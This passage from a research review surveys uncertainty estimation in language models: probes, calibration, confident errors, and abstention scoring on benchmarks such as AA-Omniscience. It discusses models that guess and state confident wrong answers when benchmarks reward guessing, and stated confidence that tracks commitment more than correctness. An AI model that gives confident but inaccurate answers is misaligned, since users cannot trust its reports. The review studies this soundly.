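| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

The probe looks fairly robust when GPT-5 grades the answers in both training and testing, but useless when AlignScore grades the test answers. The two graders evidently score long answers on different qualities. For example, some of Llama's answers to these questions were a bare "yes" or "no", and AlignScore gave these low scores. A probe trained on AlignScore grades could therefore improve its predictions somewhat by detecting missing explanations, although separating bare answers from explained ones wasn't enough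 to predict the grades well.

A small human check did not show which grader is more reliable. One of the researchers compared 50 pairs of answers from each of three datasets. Both graders agreed closely with the researcher on short answers. On news summaries, the agreement was 0.52 for GPT-5 and 0.32 for AlignScore, where 0 means no association, but the margins of error overlapped widely. The near-chance results on long answers could therefore reflect poor grading as well as poor probes. The collapse on short answers is better supported, because it appeared under all four graders that Stacey and colleagues tried.

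### Backing off to sequence probability

If probes work near their training data and sequence probability works on short answers generally, a system could switch between them. Hybrid Back-Off, which Stacey and colleagues propose, does this gradually. It computes the Mahalanobis distance of each new answer and finds its rank $r$ among the distances of the $N$ training examples. With $R = r/(N+1)$, the weight on sequence probability is

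$$W = \min(R + 0.5,\ 1)$$

and the probe gets the remaining $1-W$. An answer that lies closer to the centre than 80% of the training examples has $R = 0.2$, so sequence probability gets a weight of 0.7 and the probe 0.3. Once an answer is further out than the typical training example, the method ignores the probe. Before combining the two scores, it replaces each with its rank among all the test answers, because their scales differ. A live system that receives questions one at a time would need a stored set of answers to rank against.

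On short answers from Llama, the combination had a PRR of 0.66 in-distribution and 0.61 in the leave-one-out setting, higher than either the probe or sequence probability alone. In the other three settings it scored 0.57, the same as sequence probability, which suggests that the distance check had switched the probe off for nearly every answer. On Gemma, it scored 0.61 in the leave-one-out setting, slightly below sequence probability alone at 0.64. The method mainly protects against a badly matched probe, and improves only slightly on using no probe.

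That protection depends on a good fallback score. For Llama's long answers, the method had a PRR of 0.20 in-distribution, below the probe's 0.32, because it always gives at least half of the weight to a score that is no better than chance on those answers. Further out of distribution, the method's PRR ranged from −0.01 to 0.03.

### Why other papers report good transfer

Several papers, including the one by Liu, Pan and colleagues, report that their probes carry over well to new data. Stacey and colleagues reviewed 16 earlier papers on trained uncertainty estimators, 13 of which included a test under distribution shift. No two of those papers used the same combination of test datasets. About half tested only one type of shift, and nearly half left out a strong baseline based on token probabilities.

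Much of the disagreement disappears when results from the same kind of test are compared. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* reported good results for HUQ methods in a leave-one-out test, and ProbeDrift found the same in that setting. For Llama, HUQ-SATMD had a PRR of 0.59 after training on nine other datasets, but −0.14 after training on the medical questions alone. The original claim holds for the shift it covered but provides little evidence about larger ones.

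Uhead did much worse on ProbeDrift's real datasets than in its original tests, which used artificially generated data from several domains. Uhead was designed to check individual claims within a text, but Stacey and colleagues adapted it to score whole answers, so this isn't quite a failed replication. They also tried a published probe trained on a larger collection with detailed labels for names and other entities. It had a PRR of 0.38 on short answers and −0.02 on long ones, so more detailed training data didn't solve the problem either.

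The fine-tuned adapters in Kapoor and colleagues' study also worked on new subjects and formats. According to Stacey and colleagues, the study included a change of task but lacked a baseline from token probabilities and used fewer than three test datasets under shift. Its results show that training can beat prompting on unfamiliar questions, but not whether training beats using the probability of the answer.

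### Where in the network the signal appears

A model computes its token probabilities from its final hidden state, so the hidden state must contain at least as much information about correctness. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, measured how much more a trained classifier can extract from it. They began with the meanings of 20 sampled answers, then added token probabilities, hidden states, and finally the separate contributions of the network's components, such as its attention heads. The AUROC for two instruction-tuned models was:

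| Information available | TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | PopQA, Qwen2.5 7B | PopQA, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of samples | 0.871 | 0.882 | 0.922 | 0.893 |
| Plus token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.899 |
| Plus hidden states | 0.908 | 0.899 | 0.965 | 0.907 |
| Plus component contributions | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.913 |

Using hidden states produced a gain of up to 0.036 for Qwen and less than 0.01 for Llama. For Qwen, the gain was largest among confident errors, where a probe would be most useful. On multiple-choice questions, the gain was close to zero.

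Liang and colleagues also split the final hidden state into a part that strongly affects the token probabilities and a part that barely affects them. The second part predicted correctness well by itself, but combining it with the first gave almost no improvement over the first alone. This is evidence against the idea that models store separate information about the truth that isn't reflected in their outputs. However, the experiment shows where a classifier can extract the signal, and the network may first compute it elsewhere.

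Two papers from September 2026 reached different conclusions about whether a model's earlier layers can show that an answer is wrong. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) converted the hidden state at each layer into a token prediction, using only answers with a final confidence of at least 95%. The predictions settled in roughly the last 15% of the layers and followed the same path for right and wrong answers, so they gave no early warning of an error. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) found that confidence computed several layers before the end already predicted correctness, although it separated right from wrong answers most clearly at the final layer.

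The two findings are compatible, because restricting the comparison to very confident answers removes most of the variation in confidence that would separate right from wrong. Converting a hidden state to a token prediction also discards information that a probe could use. In ProbeDrift, probes on middle layers, well before token predictions settle, worked at least as well as probes on the last layer. Some, but not all, of that signal comes from tokens the model had already written. A probe on the last token before the answer still had an in-distribution PRR of 0.46, compared with 0.58 for the average over the answer's tokens.

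### Whether models act on the signal

A probe can detect information that has no effect on the model's behaviour. To test for an effect, researchers have to change the hidden states and check whether the behaviour changes. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describes such an experiment on Gemma 3 27B. The model answered factual questions with four options, plus a fifth for abstaining. The researchers averaged the hidden states for 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence, then subtracted the average for 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. They added this difference to the hidden states, or subtracted it from them, while the model processed 500 other questions.

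With its hidden states unchanged, the model abstained on 28.2% of the questions. Pushing the hidden states towards low confidence raised abstention to 66.5%, and pushing them towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the answered questions was 59.2% in the low-confidence setting and 53.7% in the high-confidence setting. Per 100 questions, the model gave about 20 right and 14 wrong answers in the first setting and 50 right and 43 wrong in the second, so only about half of the additional answers were right.

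This is good evidence that something in the hidden states controls abstention, but it is less certain that this something is confidence in the answer. The researchers defined high and low confidence by the gap between the model's probability for its best option and its probability for abstaining, so the difference they added included a tendency to abstain. The same hidden states also separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC of 0.59. The experiment doesn't show that the model can identify which of its answers are wrong, and it covers only one model and one multiple-choice test.

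Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, separates the two properties more directly. Models answered a question and stated their confidence, then decided whether to show the answer to a user. For four models that answer without extended reasoning, each tested twice, the AUROC of confidence stated in words was typically 0.13 higher for predicting that decision than for predicting correctness. The difference for token probabilities was typically only 0.02. In four reasoning models, stated confidence was also more strongly linked to the decision than to correctness.

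In the Gemma models, hidden states recorded just after the answer predicted whether the model would later keep or withdraw it. The direction in those hidden states that separated kept answers from withdrawn ones was almost perpendicular to the direction that separated right answers from wrong ones. If a developer trained a probe on a model's own decisions to abstain, to avoid the expense of grading answers, the probe would therefore mostly predict those decisions and give little information about which answers are correct.

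## When confidence matches correctness and when it does not

Pre-training teaches a language model to predict the next token of existing text. The training objective does not measure whether an answer is right, and it treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as unrelated strings. Base models, which have had only this training, can still be well calibrated about the meaning of their answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) proposes an explanation and tests it.

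To measure semantic confidence, the model answers each question 50 times at a temperature of 1, and a second model usually reduces each reply to a short standard form. Semantic confidence is the share of replies with the most common meaning. A model is semantically calibrated if this share matches how often the most common meaning is right. For example, across all questions with a semantic confidence of 70%, the most common meaning should be right 70% of the time.

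### Why predicting text should produce calibration

Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 70% on some group of questions but gets only 60% of them right. It could lower its loss by multiplying the probability of every wording of its top answer by about 0.64 and then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1. The top answer's share would drop from 70% to 60%, and the relative probabilities of its different wordings wouldn't change. The average loss on these questions would fall by

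$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023 \text{ nats}$$

Pre-training minimises this loss, so it should already have made such a simple improvement. The same reasoning applies to a model that is underconfident.

Making "Paris" answers less likely is difficult because a model writes one token at a time. It has to change the probability of the first token, even if that token is only "The". Let $g$ be the chance that an answer continuing with a given token ends up with the top meaning. In this example, the model has to multiply that token's probability by $1 - 0.36g$ before rescaling. The factor is 0.64 for a token that commits the answer to Paris, 1 for a token that rules Paris out, and about 0.75 for a "The" that leads to Paris 70% of the time.

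To be calibrated, a model must be able to predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing, but it doesn't need to know which answer is right.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove only parts of the argument. They show that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss, and that a model that already computes $g$ at every point needs only a small additional circuit to make the adjustment. The claim that such adjustments are easy to learn is a conjecture, because a network doesn't necessarily learn everything it could represent. The assumption that pre-training finds every easily learned improvement is also a conjecture, though a theorem from earlier work supports a weaker version, in which the best network of a given size leaves no improvement that a somewhat smaller network could represent.

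The argument covers only questions like those in the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect it to hold for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. If most of the relevant text repeats a myth, a model lowers its training loss by giving the myth a high probability.

They also suggest why image classifiers are often overconfident while base language models are not. Developers of language models usually stop training before the loss on held-out data starts to rise, whereas developers of classifiers care more about the error rate and often train past that point.

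### What tuning and reasoning change

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters, including the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. The tests used two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA) and two sets of math problems (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2). Each prompt included five worked examples to show the model which style of answer to give.

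| Model | Word or phrase | Full sentence | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Well calibrated | Well calibrated | Underconfident on mathematics |
| Instruction-tuned | Often overconfident | Often overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Calibration error was unrelated to accuracy in these tests. A small model that is less accurate than a large one can be just as well calibrated if it is also less confident.

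Reasoning breaks the condition because a model usually can't predict the answer to a hard problem before working through it. Suppose 30 of 50 reasoning chains reach the right answer and the other 20 reach many different wrong ones. Semantic confidence is only 60%, but if this pattern is typical, the most common answer is nearly always right. The scores can still rank answers well, which is why reasoning could improve the AUROC of sampling methods in *The Origins of Stochasticity*.

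The condition can also be tested without knowing the right answers. Nakkiran and colleagues trained low-rank adapters on five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's final answers directly from the question. The original model tended to be well calibrated where the adapter predicted this distribution accurately. This supports the theory, although the test covered only one model family and one dataset, GSM8K.

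Not all kinds of instruction tuning affect calibration in the same way. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, using the same loss as pre-training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and its loss doesn't favour accurate probabilities. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one that also had DPO. This fits the theory, but it is a single comparison.

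In a larger study, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) gave base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models multiple-choice questions on science, mathematics and other subjects. Most of the instruction-tuned models put nearly all their token probability on one option, an effect of tuning called polarisation. If a model gives 99% to its choice on almost every question, the probabilities contain little information about which choices are wrong.

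Polarisation was weaker in some Mistral models. Among the reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral also polarised, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept more probability on alternatives and were better calibrated. The models differed by provider rather than by size or architecture, so Müller and colleagues suspect that the providers' training methods are the cause.

### Recovering calibration from the base model

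If tuning damages calibration, the base model can help repair it. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant $\tau$ before the softmax. A $\tau$ above 1 lowers confidence without changing the chosen answer. Researchers normally choose $\tau$ using questions with known answers. Luo and colleagues instead choose the value that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's, which requires only unlabelled questions.

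The simplest version of this made the tuned model underconfident. Suppose the base model gives option B a probability of 50% and option C 20%, while the tuned model chooses C. Matching the two models would lower the tuned model's confidence in C towards 20%. But tuning usually improves accuracy, so the tuned model's choice is probably right more often than that. In the experiments, questions on which the models disagreed drove $\tau$ steadily upwards. The final method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), therefore uses only questions on which both models choose the same option.

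DACA reduced the calibration error of Gemma 3 12B Instruct on the MMLU exam questions from 0.237 to 0.086. Temperature scaling with known answers reduced it to 0.098. DACA can also use a base model from another developer. With the base version of Gemma 3 12B, it reduced GPT-4o's calibration error on medical questions from 0.212 to 0.070.

These results are for multiple-choice questions, where the model's confidence is the probability of a single letter. Luo and colleagues report that the method also works on open-ended questions. In both formats, the constant comes only from questions on which the models agree, even though the method applies it to every question. Dividing all the scores by one number also can't identify a confident error.

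### Which scores stay calibrated in tuned models

Müller and colleagues also compared four confidence scores that don't need a base model, testing them on instruction-tuned and reasoning models. They took 250 questions from each of seven datasets, ranging from school science to graduate-level problems, and sampled ten answers with step-by-step reasoning for each prompt. This produced 685,000 answers.

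Answer frequency, the share of samples that give the same answer, was the best-calibrated measure. Stated confidence clustered on a few high values and had no meaningful relationship with accuracy in the instruction-tuned models. It was more informative in some reasoning models, mainly gpt-oss on the hardest questions. P(True) was close to 1 for several models, almost regardless of whether the answer was right.

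The fourth score, claim-conditioned probability, estimates the share of probability at each token that is on alternatives that preserve the meaning, then multiplies these shares. Like the probability of a whole answer, this product approaches zero as the answer gets longer.

The good result for answer frequency may not conflict with the miscalibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found in tuned models, because the tasks differ. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the model reason about each option separately and judge it right or wrong, and repeated yes-or-no judgements may be easier to calibrate than open answers. They also judged calibration partly from plots, and answer frequency could be the best of the four scores without having a small error. Together, the two studies support sampling over stated confidence for tuned models, but they don't justify treating a 70%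 share of samples as a 70% chance of being right.

### Confident errors

A perfectly calibrated model can still make confident errors. If it is 95% confident in each of its answers to 1,000 questions, 50 of those answers are wrong. Its confidence is the same for those 50 as for the other 950.

Mistral 7B can correctly answer that the Java Trench is in the Indian Ocean, but it named the Pacific when the prompt included an instruction to be factual and precise. Suppose it named the Pacific in all ten samples. There would be one group of meanings, with a share of 1, so the semantic entropy would be

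$$-1 \times \ln 1 = 0$$

The degree-based uncertainty would also be zero, and EigV would count one meaning. Ten samples that all named the Indian Ocean would produce the same scores.

Taking more samples gives a better estimate of how often the model gives an answer, but provides no evidence about whether that answer is correct. Ten identical answers show, at 95% confidence, that the model gives this answer at least 74% of the time, and a hundred identical answers raise that lower bound to 97%.

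Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, showed that models can be highly certain of a wrong answer even when they have the knowledge to answer correctly. A follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, measured how often this happens, using TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. The procedure had three steps:

1. The model answered each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times by sampling. The researchers counted the answer as known if all six replies were right.
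2. They asked the known questions again with a different prompt, such as a request for help or a list of instructions to be accurate, and collected the errors.
3. They classed an error as confident if a certainty score was above a threshold. They chose the threshold that best separated errors from right answers in a sample with equal numbers of each.

Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions were confident, depending on the model, dataset and certainty score. That is a share of a small group of errors, as the figures for Mistral 7B show:

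| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right in all six replies (known) | 64.6% of questions | 31.1% of questions |
| Wrong after the prompt changed | 4.9% of known questions | 9.2% of known questions |
| Confident, by first-token probability | 17.6% of those errors | 39.6% of those errors |
| Confident errors on known questions | About 0.6% of all questions | About 1.1% of all questions |
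| Wrong in all six replies | 31.8% of questions | 64.2% of questions |

(The shares of all questions are approximate, because the third row uses a wider set of prompts than the second.)

The range of 9% to 43% excludes the last row, which contains most of the model's errors. Some of those errors must also be confident, for example where the model has learned a false fact, so about 1% is a lower estimate of how often a user would meet a confident error. The measurements don't give confident errors as a share of all errors, which someone filtering answers would need to know.

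Grading mistakes could inflate the measured share of confident errors. Simhi and colleagues graded by exact match, which can mark a right answer wrong because of its wording, and a model is likely to be confident in such an answer. They checked 40 supposed errors by hand and found one that was correct, but a sample of 40 is too small to rule out a higher rate of grading mistakes.

Confident errors recur across prompts more often than chance would predict. On Natural Questions, when two different kinds of prompt were compared, 13% to 41% of the confident errors made under either kind were made under both. For random sets of errors of the same size, the overlap was 4% to 14%.

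Models made errors with higher certainty after instruction tuning. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors on known questions had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Greater size didn't lower this certainty either, since Gemma 2 27B made errors with slightly higher certainty than Gemma 2 9B.

Simhi and colleagues also tested ways to detect errors. Methods based on sampling or predictive entropy did well on errors in general but much worse on confident ones, which follows almost directly from how the researchers selected the confident errors. A probe on the hidden states had a much smaller drop in performance. Training the probe on a set in which confident errors were overrepresented improved it further, but it still missed many of them.

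### Are these scores just clustering?

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* that such errors expose a flaw in most of the field. This is the position paper that proposed replacing AUROC with the share of errors caught at a very low false-alarm rate. A clustering algorithm groups unlabeled data points by similarity. It can show that a group is compact and well separated, but not that the group corresponds to anything real. On this view, semantic entropy clusters answers explicitly, and graph-based scores do so through the eigenvalues of a similarity matrix. Both measure whether a model's answers agree with each other, without checking them against the facts.

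The description fits those two families well but is less convincing for P(True), which Chen and colleagues also include. Their evidence is a plot in which hidden states with high and low P(True) form separate groups. But the model computes P(True) from its hidden states, so some separation is expected.

They also found that the scores disagree about which questions are uncertain. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the 10% of questions with the highest semantic entropy had an overlap of 0.13 with the top 10% under EigV and 0.08 with the top 10% under P(True). Two random selections of that size would overlap by about 0.05. This is a serious practical problem because the choice of score largely determines which answers a reviewer sees. The low overlap also weakens the argument that all the scores measure the same thing.

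Their critique doesn't cover token probabilities from a single answer, ensembles of separately trained models, or classifiers trained on graded answers. But a confident error usually has a high token probability too, so avoiding clustering doesn't solve the problem. Comparing different models is more promising. Simhi and colleagues found that on questions two models both knew the answers to, the models' errors overlapped by only 0.09 to 0.16. A second model might therefore expose some errors that repeated sampling from one model would miss. Trained classifiers do use information about the truth, but the ProbeDrift tests showed how much of their advantage can disappear on new kinds of questions.

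One reply to the critique is that these scores correlate with correctness. In the 2024 experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with the 0.5 expected from a score unrelated to correctness. The theory of semantic calibration explains why. Computing the score requires no labels, but the model learned its probabilities from text in which the right answer to a factual question is usually the most common one. Agreement among samples is therefore indirect evidence that an answer is correct, as long as the text was mostly right and later training hasn't distorted the probabilities.

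Chen and colleagues respond that a high AUROC comes mostly from easy cases. AUROC also doesn't show how likely an answer is to be right when all the samples agree on it. Suppose ten samples are unanimous on 90% of the questions that a model gets right and on 30% of those it gets wrong. Using unanimity to predict correctness then gives an AUROC of 0.80, whatever the model's accuracy. But a unanimous answer is right 85% of the time if the model gets 65% of all questions right, and only 14% of the time if it gets 5% right.

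The correlation therefore justifies using these scores to decide which answers to check first, but not treating an uncertainty score of zero as proof that an answer is correct. Some defenders of the scores accept this and say that uncertainty should describe what a model believes, so a confident false belief is a fault in the model rather than the score. Chen and colleagues respond that researchers already test the scores against correctness, and that users need protection from errors whatever their source. Their argument is persuasive when the scores are used to filter answers.

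### Questions with several right answers

Agreement among samples is also a poor guide when a question has several right answers. Tomov and colleagues proved that the model's distribution alone can't reveal missing knowledge in this case. To measure the effect, they adapted two datasets from earlier collections, MAQA\* with 468 questions and AmbigQA\* with 2,553.

The true distribution of answers was estimated by counting how often English Wikipedia supports each one. A search found passages containing both an answer and keywords from the question, and an entailment model checked that each passage stated the fact. For "What is the name of one princess in *Frozen*?", the counts were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, or 67% and 33%. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions.

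They then compared each uncertainty score with the model's epistemic uncertainty, the divergence between the true distribution and the model's. Each figure below is the chance that a score correctly orders two questions by epistemic uncertainty, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Each range covers six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, except for the ensembles, which combined three models at a time.

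| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Sequence probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

The ensemble did best on most of the TriviaQA comparisons but was no better than guessing on MAQA\*. This can happen with the fire triangle, for example. If one model always answers "heat", another "fuel" and a third "oxygen", they disagree as much as three models can, even though their average gives each answer a probability of one third, almost exactly the true distribution. Iterative prompting, which was designed for questions with several right answers, also scored only 0.53 to 0.60 on MAQA\*.

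The probes slightly outperformed the other scores on MAQA\*, so hidden states may contain a little extra information about missing knowledge. The proof applies only to scores computed from the distribution of answers, so it doesn't cover probes.

These results depend on what counts as uncertainty. Suppose a model names Elsa 99% of the time and Anna 1%. Both answers are right, but the model's distribution is far from the corpus's 67% and 33%, so its epistemic uncertainty is 0.89. Tomov and colleagues counted anything above 0.69 as high in one of their tests. A user who wants the name of any princess has no reason to care about this difference. The near-random results on MAQA\* therefore show that the scores can't measure how closely a model matches the corpus, not that they fail to separate right answers from wrong ones.

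### The same question in three forms

Goloburda and colleagues tested that separation directly. They took questions with several right answers and used GPT-5 to write three versions of each. The first adds a clue that leaves only one right answer, the second asks for any one of the answers, and the third removes a detail that the reader needs, for example by replacing a region's name with "that region". Human annotators checked every question and rejected or rewrote the faulty ones, which left 539 sets of three.

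Four open-weight models and GPT-4.1 answered the questions in one short sentence each, and GPT-5 graded them. For the unclear questions, only a request for clarification or a refusal counted as correct. These are the average prediction rejection ratios (PRR) for six of the 16 uncertainty scores:

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus unclear questions | All three |
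|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Degree | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Semantic density | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

(Semantic density measures how much of the probability lies on answers close in meaning to the greedy one.)

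Ambiguity made all 16 scores worse, on average, at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but their performance stayed well above the zero expected from discarding answers at random. The most elaborate methods lost their advantage. Semantic density was the best score on questions with one right answer, but on the full mixture it fell behind sequence probability, which needs only one generated answer.

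When a question has several right answers, the scores treat variety among them as a sign of error. This problem was greatest for the most accurate models. For Llama 3.3 70B, the PRR of semantic density fell from 0.81 to 0.32 and that of stated confidence from 0.76 to 0.08. For Qwen 2.5 14B, seven of the 16 scores improved slightly. Goloburda and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may have learned only one of the right answers and repeat it, while a larger model has learned several and spreads its probability among them. If so, the problem could grow as models learn more.

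Unclear questions cause the opposite error. The models asked for clarification only 0% to 3.5% of the time. They usually chose one interpretation and answered it consistently, so their uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers. In a limited test of two reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, the same decline appeared as the other sources of uncertainty were added. This test used only scores that don't need token probabilities.

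GPT-4.1's stated confidence was better at identifying wrong answers than at identifying answers to unclear questions. On questions with one right answer, it had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for sequence probability, though both figures are rough because the model made only 28 errors. Adding the 539 unclear questions reduced the AUROC of stated confidence to 0.66, while that of sequence probability barely changed, at 0.73. Since GPT-4.1 never asked for clarification, the AUROC for separating its right answers from its answers to unclear questions works out to about 0.65 for stated confidence, compared with 0.73 for sequence probability.

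## Choosing when to answer and when to abstain

Whether a system should withhold an answer depends on both its uncertainty score and how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $L$ points. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns, on average,

$$p - (1-p)L$$

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better exactly when

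$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With $L=1$ the threshold is 0.50, and with $L=3$ it is 0.75. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.40 points on average when $L=1$ and loses 0.20 when $L=3$. The SAT, an American college entrance exam, used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question. That penalty set the threshold at 0.20, the chance that a blind guess is right.

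With $L=0$, a wrong answer loses no points and the threshold is also 0, so any guess that might be right is better than abstaining. For example, randomly guessing a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while answering "I don't know" earns 0.

### Do benchmarks reward guessing?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that developers build and compare language models under the $L=0$ rule. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its rubric may give "I don't know" a lower score than a fair answer that contains false statements.

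For example, suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one model abstains, while the other guesses and gets five right. Ordinary grading gives the abstaining model 60 points and the guessing model 65. The guessing model would score 30 with $L=1$ and −40 with $L=3$.

In their account, the errors start in pre-training. A model can't work out a person's birthday from other facts in the training data, so if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain on such questions, but a developer who wants to rank high on leaderboards has a reason not to do this.

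Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target $t$ to the instructions of existing benchmarks. The prompt would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points. This is the rule above solved for $L$. (The paper gives the penalty for $t=0.75$ as 2, but the formula gives 3.) They want this in the main benchmarks because a good result on one separate hallucination test matters little if all the others reward guessing. Stating the target also makes comparisons fairer, because models can adjust to it. If the penalty is hidden, its size can determine whether a model that often abstains outscores one that rarely does.

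The mathematics is sound, but the causal claim has less support. The paper works out what an ideal test-taker would do and surveys benchmarks, but it doesn't show experimentally that different grading makes a model hallucinate less. The best supporting evidence comes from training. Damani and colleagues added a calibration penalty to the reward, which made a model's stated confidence much more accurate. Rewards therefore shape this behaviour, but a benchmark affects a model only through its developer's choices.

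Training on human preferences may put more pressure on models to answer rather than abstain than benchmarks do. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Reforming the leaderboards would not remove that incentive.

A penalty also can't prevent errors that the model makes with high confidence. A model that is 95% confident that Sydney is the capital of Australia should still answer when $L=3$. Kalai and colleagues treat falsehoods learned from training data as a separate cause of error. Their proposal should therefore reduce guessing more than it reduces confident errors.

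### AA-Omniscience

Some benchmarks already penalise wrong answers. The most prominent is AA-Omniscience, the closed-book test that Anthropic used in its September system card. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs it. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy.

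The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of answers in the four categories, the two main metrics are

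$$\text{Index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The index sets $L=1$, so a model maximises it by answering whenever it is more than 50% confident. The prompt doesn't include this threshold, and a model that takes "confident" to mean 90% will abstain too often. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model didn't answer correctly.

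These are some of the results from the launch in November 2025. The figures marked "about" follow from the published ones:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | Just under 50% | About 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | About 39% | About 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | About 22% | About −6 |
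| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | About 49% | About −10 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku answered less than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5 but scored higher on the index because it abstained much more often. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but even the model that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions.

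Scores have risen a lot since then. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and accuracy four points higher. If GPT-6 Astra were only more cautious, it would have made fewer lucky guesses and its accuracy would have fallen, so it must also have more factual knowledge or be better at recognising which questions it can't answer correctly.

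The current version, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions and leaves out earlier ones that had become too easy. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting has the best accuracy, 79%, and the best index (now called the net score), 67. It must therefore answer about 12% of the questions wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting has the lowest rate, 4%, so the most accurate model is far from the best at abstaining.

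Which of the two models is more useful depends on $L$, the penalty for a wrong answer. Carbon's net score is at most 64, so it answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly, and Fable scores higher at $L=1$. At $L=3$, Fable's answers would be worth about 43 points (79 − 3 × 12), and Carbon would score higher if it got at least half of the questions right. But Fable might abstain more if the prompt stated the higher penalty, which is one reason Kalai and colleagues want the target to be explicit.

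A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks third with 8%. The rate can also make a knowledgeable model look worse than it is. A model with 90 right answers, 8 wrong answers and 2 abstentions has a rate of 80%, while one with 20 right answers, 24 wrong answers and 56 abstentions has a rate of 30%, even though it gives three times as many wrong answers.

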